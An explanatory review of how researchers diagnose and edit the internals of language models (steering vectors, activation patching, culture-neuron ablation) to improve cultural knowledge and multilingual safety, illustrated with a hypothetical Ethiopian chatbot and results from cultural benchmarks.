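# Adapting AI Models to Many Cultures and Making Them Safer by Editing Their Internal Parts

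## What it means to edit a model instead of retraining it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a token). Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, mostly in English and a handful of other languages. The models answer questions about some cultures much better than others, and their safety training is less reliable outside English. The usual response is retraining, or training the model further on more data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have worked on an alternative called targeted editing, in which they look for the internal parts of a trained model responsible for a given behaviour and change only those. Targeted editing is attractive mainly because it might need far fewer examples than retraining.

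Suppose a company offers a chatbot in Ethiopia. When a user asks in Amharic what small children there usually eat as a snack, the chatbot suggests peanut-butter crackers, a reasonable answer for the United States. The chatbot also gives American answers to questions about school sports and holidays. Little Amharic text exists online, and the company has only a few hundred questions with answers from local people. The company can train the whole model on them, or use them to find and adjust the parts of the model that produce the American answers.

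Real errors are more mixed than that. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) reviewed GPT-4's wrong answers and classed nearly half of the Ethiopian ones as stereotypes. The model often answered questions about food in West Java with seblak, a famous local dish, and it tended to give South Korean answers to questions about North Korea. Suppressing something "American" inside the model would not fix any of these errors.

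The shortage of text behind the example is very common. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that people speak more than 7,000 languages, but data is easily available for only about 1,500 and is often of poor quality. The datasets that teach models to follow instructions are almost entirely English. The gap also reinforces itself, because developers increasingly train on text written by other models, which write best in the languages that already have plenty of data. Collecting more data depends on people whose circumstances can change. In Aya, a volunteer project run by the research lab of the company Cohere, 35 Burmese contributors made a strong start but withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

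### What "multicultural" and "safe" mean

A developer who wants a multicultural model may want it to reflect local facts (when people in a region eat dinner), norms (whether eating with the left hand is offensive in India), or values (how much leisure matters). Local people can confirm facts, though they often disagree about everyday ones. On values there is only a range of opinion, so a model that always gives the most common view misrepresents the population.

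Developers editing a model also have to choose between serving several cultures and imitating one. A chatbot with users in many countries should adapt to each of them. A researcher simulating a survey wants the model to answer as a member of one group would. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this second use. An edit that made the model answer every user as an Ethiopian would could work for simulating Ethiopian survey respondents, but it would not suit the chatbot.

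Four tests recur in this research. One of them, BLEnD, covers everyday facts. Myung and colleagues wrote 500 question templates on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, and applied them to 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. Normally five local people answered each question, and a model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any of theirs. The models they tested in 2024 averaged 79% on the United States in English and 12% on Ethiopia in Amharic. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 33 language-culture pairs for a public competition. GPT-4.1, by then an older OpenAI model, averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer sets. It scored 85% on Singapore in English and 31% on Morocco in Arabic. The language of the question also affected its scores. On Ireland it scored 60% in English and 41% in Irish, but on France it did better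 in French.

BLEnD's short-answer scores should be interpreted carefully because the scoring compares wording. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about Azerbaijani snacks with a plausible full sentence on pakhlava, which was likely to fail the match because of its form. BLEnD's multiple-choice version avoids this problem, but the best system in the 2026 competition scored 96.78% on it, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

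In *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) addressed a different weakness of multiple choice. Their 1,696 questions cover 45 regions, and they kept a question only if at least four of five local annotators agreed on an answer. They found that ignoring the question and picking the option whose wording was statistically closest to the country's name scored 40%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they made a Hard version, which turns each question into four true-or-false judgements and gives credit only if all four are right. People scored 92.4% on the Hard version, while the best model of the time scored 61%, down from about 90% on the Easy, multiple-choice version.

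NormAd, by Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), tests whether a model can apply a norm as well as know it. It contains 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and the model must judge whether a character's behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. In one story, a dinner guest empties his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The Egyptian norm is to leave a little, so the correct answer is "unacceptable". The model sees the story with only the country's name, with the country and a general value such as respect for the host, or with the specific rule. If a model fails with only the country but succeeds with the rule, it can apply the norm but did not recall it. Even with the rule, the best models of 2024 scored below 82%, while people scored above 95%. One reservation is that GPT-4 wrote the stories from an Australian reference guide.

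For values, Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *WorldValuesBench*, used the World Values Survey, which put hundreds of questions to 94,728 people. The model receives a few attributes of a respondent, such as country and education, and predicts a rating. The score compares the spread of the model's ratings with the spread of human ones. With all ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and with U and V as the cumulative distributions of the human and model answers, the distance is

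W₁ = ∫₀¹ |U(r) − V(r)| dr

The score measures how far the model's answers would have to shift to match the human ones. If everybody in a group answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always predicts 2 is off by about 0.11, and one that always predicts 10 is off by the maximum of 1. In 2024, GPT-3.5 came within 0.2 of the distribution of human answers on 75% of 36 sampled questions.

"Safe" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in debates about AI escaping human control. A safe model refuses harmful requests in every language it supports, without refusing harmless requests that resemble them (over-refusal). Peppin and colleagues reproduce results from 2024 in which GPT-4 gave both harmful answers and irrelevant ones more often in lower-resource languages. They add that safety tests have to reconcile harms that are the same everywhere with harms that depend on local context. The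 cultural problem and the safety problem therefore overlap for the Ethiopian chatbot.

### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers on editing models through their internals, describes the parts that matter for editing. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, fixed during training. Activations are the values the model computes with those weights as it processes an input, so they change with every prompt.

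The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector for each token is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice, first through attention and then through a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Because each step only adds, researchers can split the final output into contributions from individual parts and ask how much each one matters.

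Attention consists of many heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. One pair of its weight matrices determines which tokens it draws on, and another pair determines what it copies from them. This is how the word "Ethiopia" early in a question can influence the answer at the end.

The MLP consists of neurons, each with two weight vectors, k and v. The neuron compares k with the incoming stream to get an activation, s = σ(k · x′), where σ is a fixed function that damps weak matches. It then adds s times v to the stream. In an idealised case, k would match questions about Ethiopian food and v would make the word "injera" more likely.

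Few actual neurons stand for a single concept. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons by using directions in activation space that each span many neurons. A direction that stands for a recognisable concept is called a feature. To find features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the stream has dimensions. A circuit is a set of connected neurons and heads that together carry out one identifiable computation.

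### Three kinds of edit

The lightest edit leaves the weights alone and adds a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Al Ghussin and colleagues built theirs by running 1,000 sentences in a target language through the model, averaging the activations at one layer, and subtracting the average for other languages. When the model answers a question, they add the result v to the stream h:

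h′ = h + βv

That leaves only the layer and the strength β to choose, and the researchers tried β values of 1, 3 and 5. A similar method scales a neuron's activation up or down, or sets it to zero. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment that switched off neurons specific to Chinese, after which the model replied in English. Such edits last only while the developer applies them.

A developer can make a lasting edit by calculating new values for a small group of weights and storing them in the model. In the research talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov describes removing personal data this way. His group translated the output vectors of particular MLP neurons into the words they promote, lowered the scores of the offending words, and converted the result back into weights, without any training.

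The remaining option is to train only selected heads or neurons and freeze the rest of the model. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, took a small Llama model that could already judge whether an Indonesian text was positive or negative, and identified the heads responsible for that skill, on average 63 out of 512. They then trained those heads, along with the model's normalisation layers, on 25 to 100 examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau. This changed about 2.4% of the weights.

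### How retraining differs

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs far fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices, whose product it adds to a weight matrix. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has only 65,536 numbers to train. Developers usually attach these adapters throughout the model without checking which layers produce the behaviour they want to change.

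In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this kind of training. A developer can train all the weights, a LoRA adapter, or a handful of selected neurons this way. It counts as an edit if somebody first identified the part to change, regardless of the training method.

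### Why an edit might need few examples

A few hundred answers from Ethiopia are too few to determine billions of weights. Many different settings of the weights would reproduce those answers, and a good share of them would do badly on new questions or damage unrelated abilities. But if the model already has the relevant knowledge, training only has to change when the model uses it. If the developer also knows which part of the model controls this, they can freeze everything else. That leaves few weights to set, so a few examples should be enough.

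The reasoning is plausible but has gaps. LoRA also trains few numbers, so the advantage of editing must come partly from knowing where to edit. Finding that place also takes data, which should be included in any count of the examples editing needs. Al Ghussin and colleagues needed their 1,000 sentences per language plus a set of test questions to choose the layer, and Nur'aini and colleagues needed labelled Indonesian text.

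The argument also requires that the model has the ability, that the ability is localised in a part somebody can find, and that the developer can change only that part.

Nur'aini and colleagues say their method can adapt a skill the model already has but cannot build one from scratch. GPT-4.1 scored better on Ireland in English than in Irish, which hints that some cultural knowledge is present but unused. Where the knowledge is missing, the Ethiopian company has to supply it, whichever neurons it edits.

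Localisation is more doubtful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, points to evidence that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and that some representations extend over several layers. Nur'aini and colleagues found that disabling their chosen heads cut accuracy in Indonesian by 53%, compared with 14% for random heads outside the circuit, so the chosen heads do matter to the ability. Training those heads raised accuracy in the new languages from 49.8% to 54.4%, but training the random heads instead raised it almost as high, to 53.6%, so the heads an ability depends on are not always the only useful ones to train.

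An edit that takes little compute can also achieve little if its target is poorly chosen. Al Ghussin and colleagues used vectors that represented languages but tested them on cultures, so Spain and Mexico had to share one vector for Spanish. The best settings gained 1.5 percentage points for individual places, and other settings made the answers worse.

If parts of a model have several functions, it is also difficult to change one function without affecting the others. Zhang and colleagues report a study in which steering a model towards joy made it less careful about privacy. A neuron that helps a model answer questions about Ethiopian food might also help it answer questions about Eritrea or bread. Belinkov, who favours this line of work, concedes that interpretability research has so far dealt mostly with simple tasks and small models, where such side effects are easier to spot than in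 a chatbot with many uses.

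## Finding out whether the model lacks knowledge or fails to use it

An edit can only bring out what a model already knows, so before choosing a repair, a developer has to find out whether the model's wrong answers come from missing knowledge or from not using what it has learned.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how often models lack a fact and how often they have stored it but fail to recall it. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and let it continue. Then they asked four ordinary questions about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they couldn't reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of them. Facts from rarely visited pages were almost as likely to be stored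 as popular ones, but much harder to recall.

Smaller models lacked far more of the facts. The version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters was missing 85% of them, and the version with 27 billion was missing 23%. Editing a model requires access to its weights, which usually means choosing a smaller open model, so a company should expect more missing knowledge than the GPT-5 figures suggest. Training data may also cover everyday habits less well than Wikipedia facts, because people seldom write them down.

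### Asking with and without the country

The simplest test is to ask each question twice, once as a local user would ask it and once with the country named. For example, the Ethiopian company could ask its chatbot 200 short-answer questions in Amharic, then repeat them with "I live in Ethiopia" added at the start.

| | Right with the country named | Wrong with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 46 | 4 |
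| Wrong without it | 64 | 86 |

The score rises from 50 out of 200 (25%) to 110 (55%), a gap of 30 percentage points. On 64 questions, the chatbot had the answer but did not apply it to an Amharic speaker. The 86 questions it got wrong both times may reflect missing knowledge, though some of those answers may still be stored. Comparing the results question by question also shows that naming the country turned four correct answers into wrong ones.

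With multiple choice, the company has to allow for guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among n options, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/n

A score of 55% with two options therefore corresponds to knowing only 10% of the answers.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, ran this test on a large scale. In their opening example, GPT-4o answered "orange" when they asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green", the usual colour in Japan, when they added "in Japan" to the question. They wrote or adapted nearly 12,000 questions about first names, cities, customs and food for Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each question had two options, and for the four countries other than the United States, one option was American. They call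 the difference in results between asking with and without the country named the explicit–implicit localization gap.

The gap was above 10 points for most of the seven models. It averaged 35 points for the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and 22 for the version with 27 billion. The largest gap was 68 points, for Bengali in Aya, a model built to be multilingual. Putting a single local word, such as "baklava" or "rickshaw", in front of the question closed most of the gap, even without the country's name.

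These figures probably overstate how much knowledge went unused. The researchers compared English questions that named the country with questions in the local language that did not, so a model that reads Bengali poorly would show a large gap for that reason alone. The Ethiopian company avoids this problem by asking in Amharic both times. GPT-4o also declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions when they didn't name a country. It is sensible not to guess where a stranger lives, so these refusals are not evidence that the model had knowledge it failed to use.

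### Finding the layers involved

The same researchers then used activation patching to look for where in Gemma 2 9B the country takes effect. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt (the source), save an activation, and write it over the corresponding activation while the model processes another prompt (the target). If the model's answer to the target prompt changes, the saved activation carried something that affects the answer.

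Here the source was a question with the country named and the target was the same question without it. The researchers saved the residual stream h at the last token after layer j and made the replacement

h_target(j) ← h_source(j)

They repeated this for every layer. A patch near the end of the model could carry over the source's answer, so they labelled the options A and B in the source and 1 and 2 in the target. If the patched model answered "A", it had copied the source's answer. If it picked the local option by its number, the patch had transferred the culture and the model had still answered the target question itself.

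Patches in early layers did little, because later layers could still draw on the rest of the target prompt. Patches in late layers copied the source's letter. Patches in the middle layers made the local answer with the target's own number much more likely at about layer 23 of 42, and this effect faded by about layer 30. When the source was in a different language from the target and did not name the country, the effect appeared in the same layers but was weaker. The language of a question therefore seems to work through the same part of the model as an explicit country name.

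Because of that result, the researchers tried adding the missing push directly, using a steering vector made from the difference between prompts that named the country and prompts that did not. On two-option questions for Turkey, the share of local answers rose from 56% to 70%, compared with 91% when the prompt named Turkey. A vector that only steered the model away from American answers could have produced much of that gain. In a harder version with five options, each from a different country, steering raised the score from 29% to 53% for Turkey and from 42% to 72% for Bangladesh, but only from 23% to 31% for France. Naming the country gave 84–91% throughout. The steering figures come from the best layer and strength for each country, so they may somewhat overstate the effect.

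Steering did better on open-ended writing. The researchers asked for 30 responses to each of 24 prompts, such as requests for a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish. Naming the country made the responses more alike and, according to GPT-4o, more stereotyped. In every language, the steered responses were more varied than the ones produced by naming the country. GPT-4o also rated them more faithful to the culture in all languages but Turkish, and less stereotyped in all but French. Most of these differences are small compared with their margins of error. The clearest are in Bengali, where faithfulness rose from 0.18 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in English, where the stereotype score fell from 0.40 to 0.16.

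No one from these countries judged the texts. In the published samples, the vectors moved the model towards the right region but sometimes to the wrong country. When asked for a traditional dance, the model with the Turkish vector described the dabke, which comes from the Levant, and with the Bangladeshi vector it described Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India.

### Recognising a name and recalling it

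In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tried to distinguish more sharply between knowledge a model lacks and knowledge it has but doesn't express. They chose 27 roles, such as the sun god or the theft of fire, from a folklore index and listed who fills each one in ten traditions, from Greek and Norse to Finnish and Mesopotamian. They tested the resulting 270 pairs of role and culture on 18 open models with up to about 35 billion parameters.

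The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, to measure what the model encodes. The model read a sentence that gave a figure's name and role but not the culture, and the probe predicted which of the ten cultures the figure belonged to. Separately, the researchers gave the model the culture and role and asked for the name. They worded the question five ways and counted the pair as correct if at least three wordings produced the right name. The two tests together place each pair in one of four groups.

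| Probe identifies the culture | Model produces the name | Share of each model's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 51–76% |
| No | No | 10–33% |
| Yes | Yes | 5–24% |
| No | Yes | 6% or less |

Chelombitko and colleagues call the first group suppressed in decoding and the second representationally flat, meaning that the activations barely distinguish the cultures. The ranges cover the 18 models, and the shares are percentages of all pairs, including those the model got right. The two groups average 65% and 18%, so about four-fifths of the failures were suppressed in decoding.

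"Suppressed" is a stronger claim than the experiment can support, because the probe's sentence already contains the name. A model that has just read "Väinämöinen" can represent the word as Finnish without being able to produce it when asked who stole fire in Finnish myth. Part of the signal comes from spelling alone. A classifier given only the letters of the names scored 60%, compared with an average of 79% for the probes and 10% for chance.

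The researchers added a multiple-choice test in which the options were the ten figures who fill the same role in the ten cultures. The models averaged 67% on it and 26% when they had to produce the name themselves, so the form of the probe's task can't be the whole explanation. But the options again supply the names, and a model can choose correctly by knowing which name sounds Finnish, so both comparisons are between recognition and recall.

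If a model had learned the Finnish name but a more famous one kept displacing it, its wrong answers should repeat that famous name. But when a model failed on all five wordings, its answers agreed on their first word only 1.1% of the time, which looks more like guessing. There was still some pull towards famous traditions in the multiple-choice test, where 49% of the errors on Roman figures were the Greek counterpart.

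Chelombitko and colleagues recommend output-side repairs, such as retrieval (having the model look facts up), reranking several candidate answers, or training on cultural questions. They argue that more text from under-represented cultures would mainly help with the smaller, representationally flat group. They base this on evidence that the correct names emerge late in the model. When they applied the model's final output step to the residual stream at each layer (the logit lens), the correct name began to rank first only in the last 12% of layers. In their patching experiments, swapping activations between two cultures' prompts had the most effect in the last quarter of the model.

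The patching result is weaker support than it seems. A late patch tends to carry over the source's finished answer whatever the subject. Veselovsky and colleagues controlled for this with their option labels, but this experiment had no such control. Retrieval would also help if the model didn't know the names at all, so its success could not confirm the diagnosis.

Changing the language gave better evidence of unexpressed knowledge. The researchers asked the questions in English and in a language of the culture, and counted a pair as recovered if either version succeeded. Recovery was 8 percentage points higher than with the better single language, and extra English wordings did not account for the gain. The models did better in English on Greek and Egyptian figures, and slightly better in the local language on Chinese and Finnish ones. A chatbot could not achieve the whole gain, because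 it would have to choose between the two answers without an answer key.

### When the culture appears inside the model

The version in *CulTrace*, by Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025), supports repairs at an earlier stage. They trained a second language model, with a separate LoRA adapter for each layer, to describe in sentences what the first model's activations represented. They studied three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using English questions about ten cultures from BLEnD and a similar set built from web text.

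The descriptions followed a regular order, with the domain of the question first, then the culture, then the answer. One question was about snacks in South Korean shopping malls. At layer 8 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, the description mentioned a popular snack. From layers 10 to 14 it placed the snack in Japan, at layer 18 it switched to Korea, and at layer 22 it named hotteok, the filled pancake that the model gave as its answer.

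The correct culture appeared in later layers for less represented countries. On BLEnD questions, it first appeared in Llama at layer 12.8 on average for China and 13.2 for the United States, but at 17.9 for Ethiopia and 21.9 for Algeria. In earlier layers, the descriptions often named a broader region or a neighbouring country, such as North Africa or Morocco for Algeria. Each model also had a default culture that appeared for almost any country, Japan in Llama and the United States in Gemma. Yu and colleagues conclude that repairs should target the middle layers, where the model selects a culture.

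The questions named the country, so the delay cannot come from a failure to guess where the user lives. It may partly come from the decoder, which is itself a language model and could need a stronger signal to output "Algeria" than "Japan". The researchers showed that the decoder's descriptions depend on the activations, since descriptions decoded from science questions matched the model's own explanations much less closely. But they did not change any activations, so it is unknown whether making "Algeria" appear earlier would improve the answers.

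*CulTrace* and the mythology study recommend different places to intervene, and neither tested an edit at the place it recommends. Veselovsky and colleagues' interventions worked in layers 23 to 30 of 42, which are closer to the middle than to the output. This result gives some support to Yu and colleagues' recommendation for cases where the model has the answer but needs the right culture. It provides little evidence about names the model cannot recall even when the prompt states the culture.

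### Why a readable signal may be useless to the model

A probe may extract information from the activations that the model can't use, because the probe is a separately trained program and can rely on patterns that the model's later layers don't use. Yet much of this evidence depends on the assumption that the model could use whatever a probe can extract.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested the assumption on a probe that detects whether Gemma 2 9B will call a statement true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features once by how strongly the probe relied on them and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features reversed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features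 that ranked near the top only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%.

Relying on a probe can lead someone to edit the wrong layer, because the layers where a probe finds information aren't always the ones that affect the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this mismatch in image models that count objects. A probe could extract the count from certain activations in the last layer, even though replacing them had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations changed the answer, although a probe found little about the count there.

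An edit can fail even when a probe is nearly perfect. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on a Qwen model separated hazardous cases from benign ones almost without error, but the model caught only 65 of 144 hazards. Steering through sparse autoencoder features corrected none of the 79 it missed. Another steering method corrected 19 of them but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. The task was not cultural, but the company would face the same problem if a probe clearly detected Ethiopia in the model's activations while the model gave an American answer.

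Tests that make the model produce the answer avoid this difficulty. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models definitions and asked for the word. When a model had failed 21 times, they told it the first letter and asked again. In English, this raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with another attempt without the letter, while a wrong letter lowered it. In Chinese, giving the first character raised it by 30 points. The hint almost never led the models to produce invented words, which they could not have learned. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a similar test for facts, supplying the first token of the answer and comparing its effect with that of plausible wrong beginnings.

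Xia and colleagues also showed why multiple choice is weaker evidence. When they replaced the right word with the best-fitting wrong one, the models still chose that option 28–41% of the time, so a model can choose a word because it fits the definition, without any stored knowledge. The letter test is also limited, since a model might search for any suitable word that starts with that letter. The hint would reveal more in Amharic than in English because each Amharic character stands for a consonant and a vowel. The company should therefore also try giving wrong characters as hints.

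Letting a model reason before it answers is another hint that requires no access to its internals. Calderon and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped models built for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. Veselovsky and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and Chelombitko and colleagues switched reasoning off where a model offered it. With reasoning on, current models may therefore leave less of their knowledge unexpressed than these two studies suggest.

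### Choosing a remedy

Most models will show a mixture of faults, so the company should sort its failed questions before deciding what to edit.

- If the answer is right with the country named and wrong without it, the model has the knowledge and does not apply it to this user. The company should first put the country in the prompt, which costs almost nothing and beat steering on every country in the five-option test. An edit is worth trying if the prompt makes the answers repetitive or stereotyped.
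- If the answer is wrong with the country named but appears after a correct first character, after reasoning, or in another language, the model probably has the fact and cannot reliably recall it. The company can allow more reasoning or ask in two languages. An edit is also a reasonable option, provided the company tests it on questions that played no part in making it.
- If the model only picks the answer from a list, or only a probe detects the culture, the diagnosis is open. The company should patch or steer the activations on a few dozen questions and see whether the answers improve. If they do not, it should plan as though the knowledge were missing.
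- If every test fails, the company has to supply the facts through retrieval or further training.

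## Locating the parts that carry cultural knowledge

Suppose the Ethiopian company has found that many of its chatbot's wrong answers become correct when the prompt names the country. To edit the model, the company has to know which of roughly a million neurons to change. Two research groups have published methods for finding culture neurons, meaning neurons whose removal damages answers about cultures more than other answers. One method counts how often neurons fire, the other estimates how much they contribute to a correct answer, and the two methods find culture neurons in different parts of the model.

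### Counting how often neurons fire

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, adapted an existing technique for finding neurons specific to one language. They ran texts from six cultures (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian) through four open models and recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron's activation was above zero. If q_m is a neuron's firing rate for culture m, they turn the six rates into shares that add up to 1 and take the entropy H of those shares:

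p_m = q_m / (q_1 + … + q_6)

H = −Σ p_m ln p_m

A low entropy means the neuron fires mostly for one culture. For example, a neuron might fire on 60% of the tokens in Persian texts and on 5% in texts from each of the other five cultures. These rates add up to 0.85, so the shares are 0.706 for Persian and 0.059 for each of the others. The entropy is 0.25 from the Persian share plus 0.83 from the other five combined, or 1.08 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). A neuron that fired equally often for all six cultures would have an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79 nats.

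The researchers' method, CAPE (culture activation probability entropy), keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Because the calculation divides out each neuron's overall firing rate, a neuron that fires a hundred times less often than another in every culture gets the same score. The original technique for languages therefore also sets a minimum firing rate.

The texts, about 10 million tokens per culture, included proverbs, poems, etiquette rules and survey answers such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("Family is important in my life"). A neuron that fires on that sentence may be responding only to the German language. To filter out such neurons, Namazifard and Galke calculated the same score on Wikipedia articles in the six languages and removed every neuron that was specific to a language. On average, 57% of the culture neurons remained, most of them in the upper layers,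 close to the output.

The researchers then set the remaining neurons' activations to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose on texts from the matching culture and hardly changed on the others. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Switching off only the neurons left after the subtraction raised perplexity about three-quarters as much as switching off all the culture neurons.

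These results show that the neurons matter for predicting certain kinds of text, but it is less clear that they carry cultural knowledge. Wikipedia is formal, whereas the cultural texts included slang, irony and dialect. A neuron that responds to German slang would rarely fire on Wikipedia, so it could remain after the subtraction even though it responds to language rather than culture. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the model can answer a question about children's snacks. Namazifard and Galke report that they found no neurons shared by all six cultures, but their score could hardly have found any, since a neuron that fires evenly for all six has the highest possible entropy.

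### Estimating what a neuron contributes to an answer

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, argued that culture, unlike language, does not show in every token of a text. Their method, CULNIG, therefore starts from the answer to a cultural question and estimates how much less likely the correct answer would be if a given neuron were switched off.

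Testing this directly would take far too long. Gemma 3 12B has about 1.13 million candidate neurons, and the researchers used 12,701 multiple-choice questions, so ablating one neuron at a time would take more than 14 billion runs. They used an estimate instead. Let P(u) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is u, and let a be its actual activation. Near a, a straight line approximates the curve:

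P(u) ≈ P(a) + P′(a)(u − a)

Switching the neuron off means setting u to 0, which gives

P(a) − P(0) ≈ a × P′(a)

The right-hand side is the neuron's attribution score, which is its activation times the gradient. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train models, computes the gradient for all neurons at once.

For example, suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60, the neuron's activation is 2, and the probability rises by 0.04 for each unit of activation. The score is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, so switching the neuron off should lower the probability to about 0.52.

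The estimate can be far off when the curve bends. If P(u) = 1/(1 + e^(1 − 1.5u)), the probability at an activation of 2 is 0.88 and the slope is about 0.16, for a score of 0.31. Setting the activation to 0 lowers the probability to 0.27, a drop of 0.61. The score is only about half the actual drop because the curve has flattened at an activation of 2. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a small forum experiment on Gemma 2 2B, found that a similar score picked out candidates well but overestimated the effect of larger changes. It makes sense to rank neurons with such scores and then check the chosen ones by ablation, as Yamamoto and colleagues did.

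For each question, they took each neuron's highest score on any token. Averaging over all tokens worked much worse, because most tokens have nothing to do with culture. They then added up the scores over all questions, giving more weight to questions where the model assigned the correct answer a higher probability. This is a drawback for the Ethiopian company, because the method mainly finds the neurons behind answers the model already gets right. The questions the model gets wrong, which are why the company wants to edit it, have little effect on the scores.

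High-scoring neurons can also have little to do with culture, so the researchers added two controls. One discounts neurons that help with any multiple-choice question, for instance by following the instruction to reply with a letter. The researchers removed the question, kept the options and instructions, recalculated the scores, and subtracted these from the original scores. Without this step, they selected fewer neurons, but ablating them did more damage to the model's general abilities.

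Other neurons respond only to a country's name. To find them, the researchers wrote short reading exercises that require no knowledge of the country, since the answer is always a country mentioned in the passage, such as the one where Matthew found an internship. They excluded the 1% of neurons that scored highest on these exercises. With this filter, the ablated Llama 3.1 8B still solved 96% of the held-out exercises, compared with none without it.

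In Gemma 3 12B, 8,087 neurons remained, about 0.7% of the candidates. Most were MLP neurons. The rest were single entries in the vectors that attention heads use to choose and copy information, which Yamamoto and colleagues also count as neurons.

### What the models lost

The researchers located the neurons using BLEnD questions about food, work and sport. They then switched these neurons off and tested the models on the other BLEnD topics (education, family and holidays). They also used other benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, which tests general knowledge, and MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. For comparison, they switched off ten random sets of neurons of the same size and averaged the results.

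| Model and test | Original score (%) | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, BLEnD | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, CulturalBench | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, CommonsenseQA | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MRPC | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BLEnD | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CulturalBench | 70.5 | 36.9 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
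| Llama 3.1 8B, MRPC | 73.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |

Corrected for guessing among four options, Gemma's BLEnD score fell from 52% to 17%, while its MRPC score didn't fall at all. The small loss on CommonsenseQA may be partly cultural, since that test includes questions such as which island country ferrets are popular in.

In Llama, the same procedure selected neurons that also support general knowledge. The model lost 25 points on CommonsenseQA, nearly as much as the 28 it lost on BLEnD. That loss is too large to be explained by a few questions about ferrets. Editing these neurons would risk changing many answers unrelated to culture, so the company would have to repeat these tests on its own model.

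The company's chatbot writes its own answers in Amharic, so BLEnD's short-answer questions, asked in the local languages, are a more relevant test. Removing the culture neurons lowered Gemma's score on them from 51.1% to 42.8%, while removing random neurons lowered it to 49.1%. Taking out the culture neurons had lowered its multiple-choice score much more. The researchers had located these neurons with English multiple-choice questions, and some of them may help the model choose between options more than recall an answer. In Llama, removing the culture neurons cut the short-answer score by more than half.

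Values were affected less consistently. On WorldValuesBench, where the researchers asked the models to predict a country's most common survey answer, Gemma's score fell from 64.1 to 58.5 (guessing would score about 50), while the scores of Phi-4 and Falcon 3 rose slightly. The neurons located with everyday facts may therefore not be the ones a model uses to represent values.

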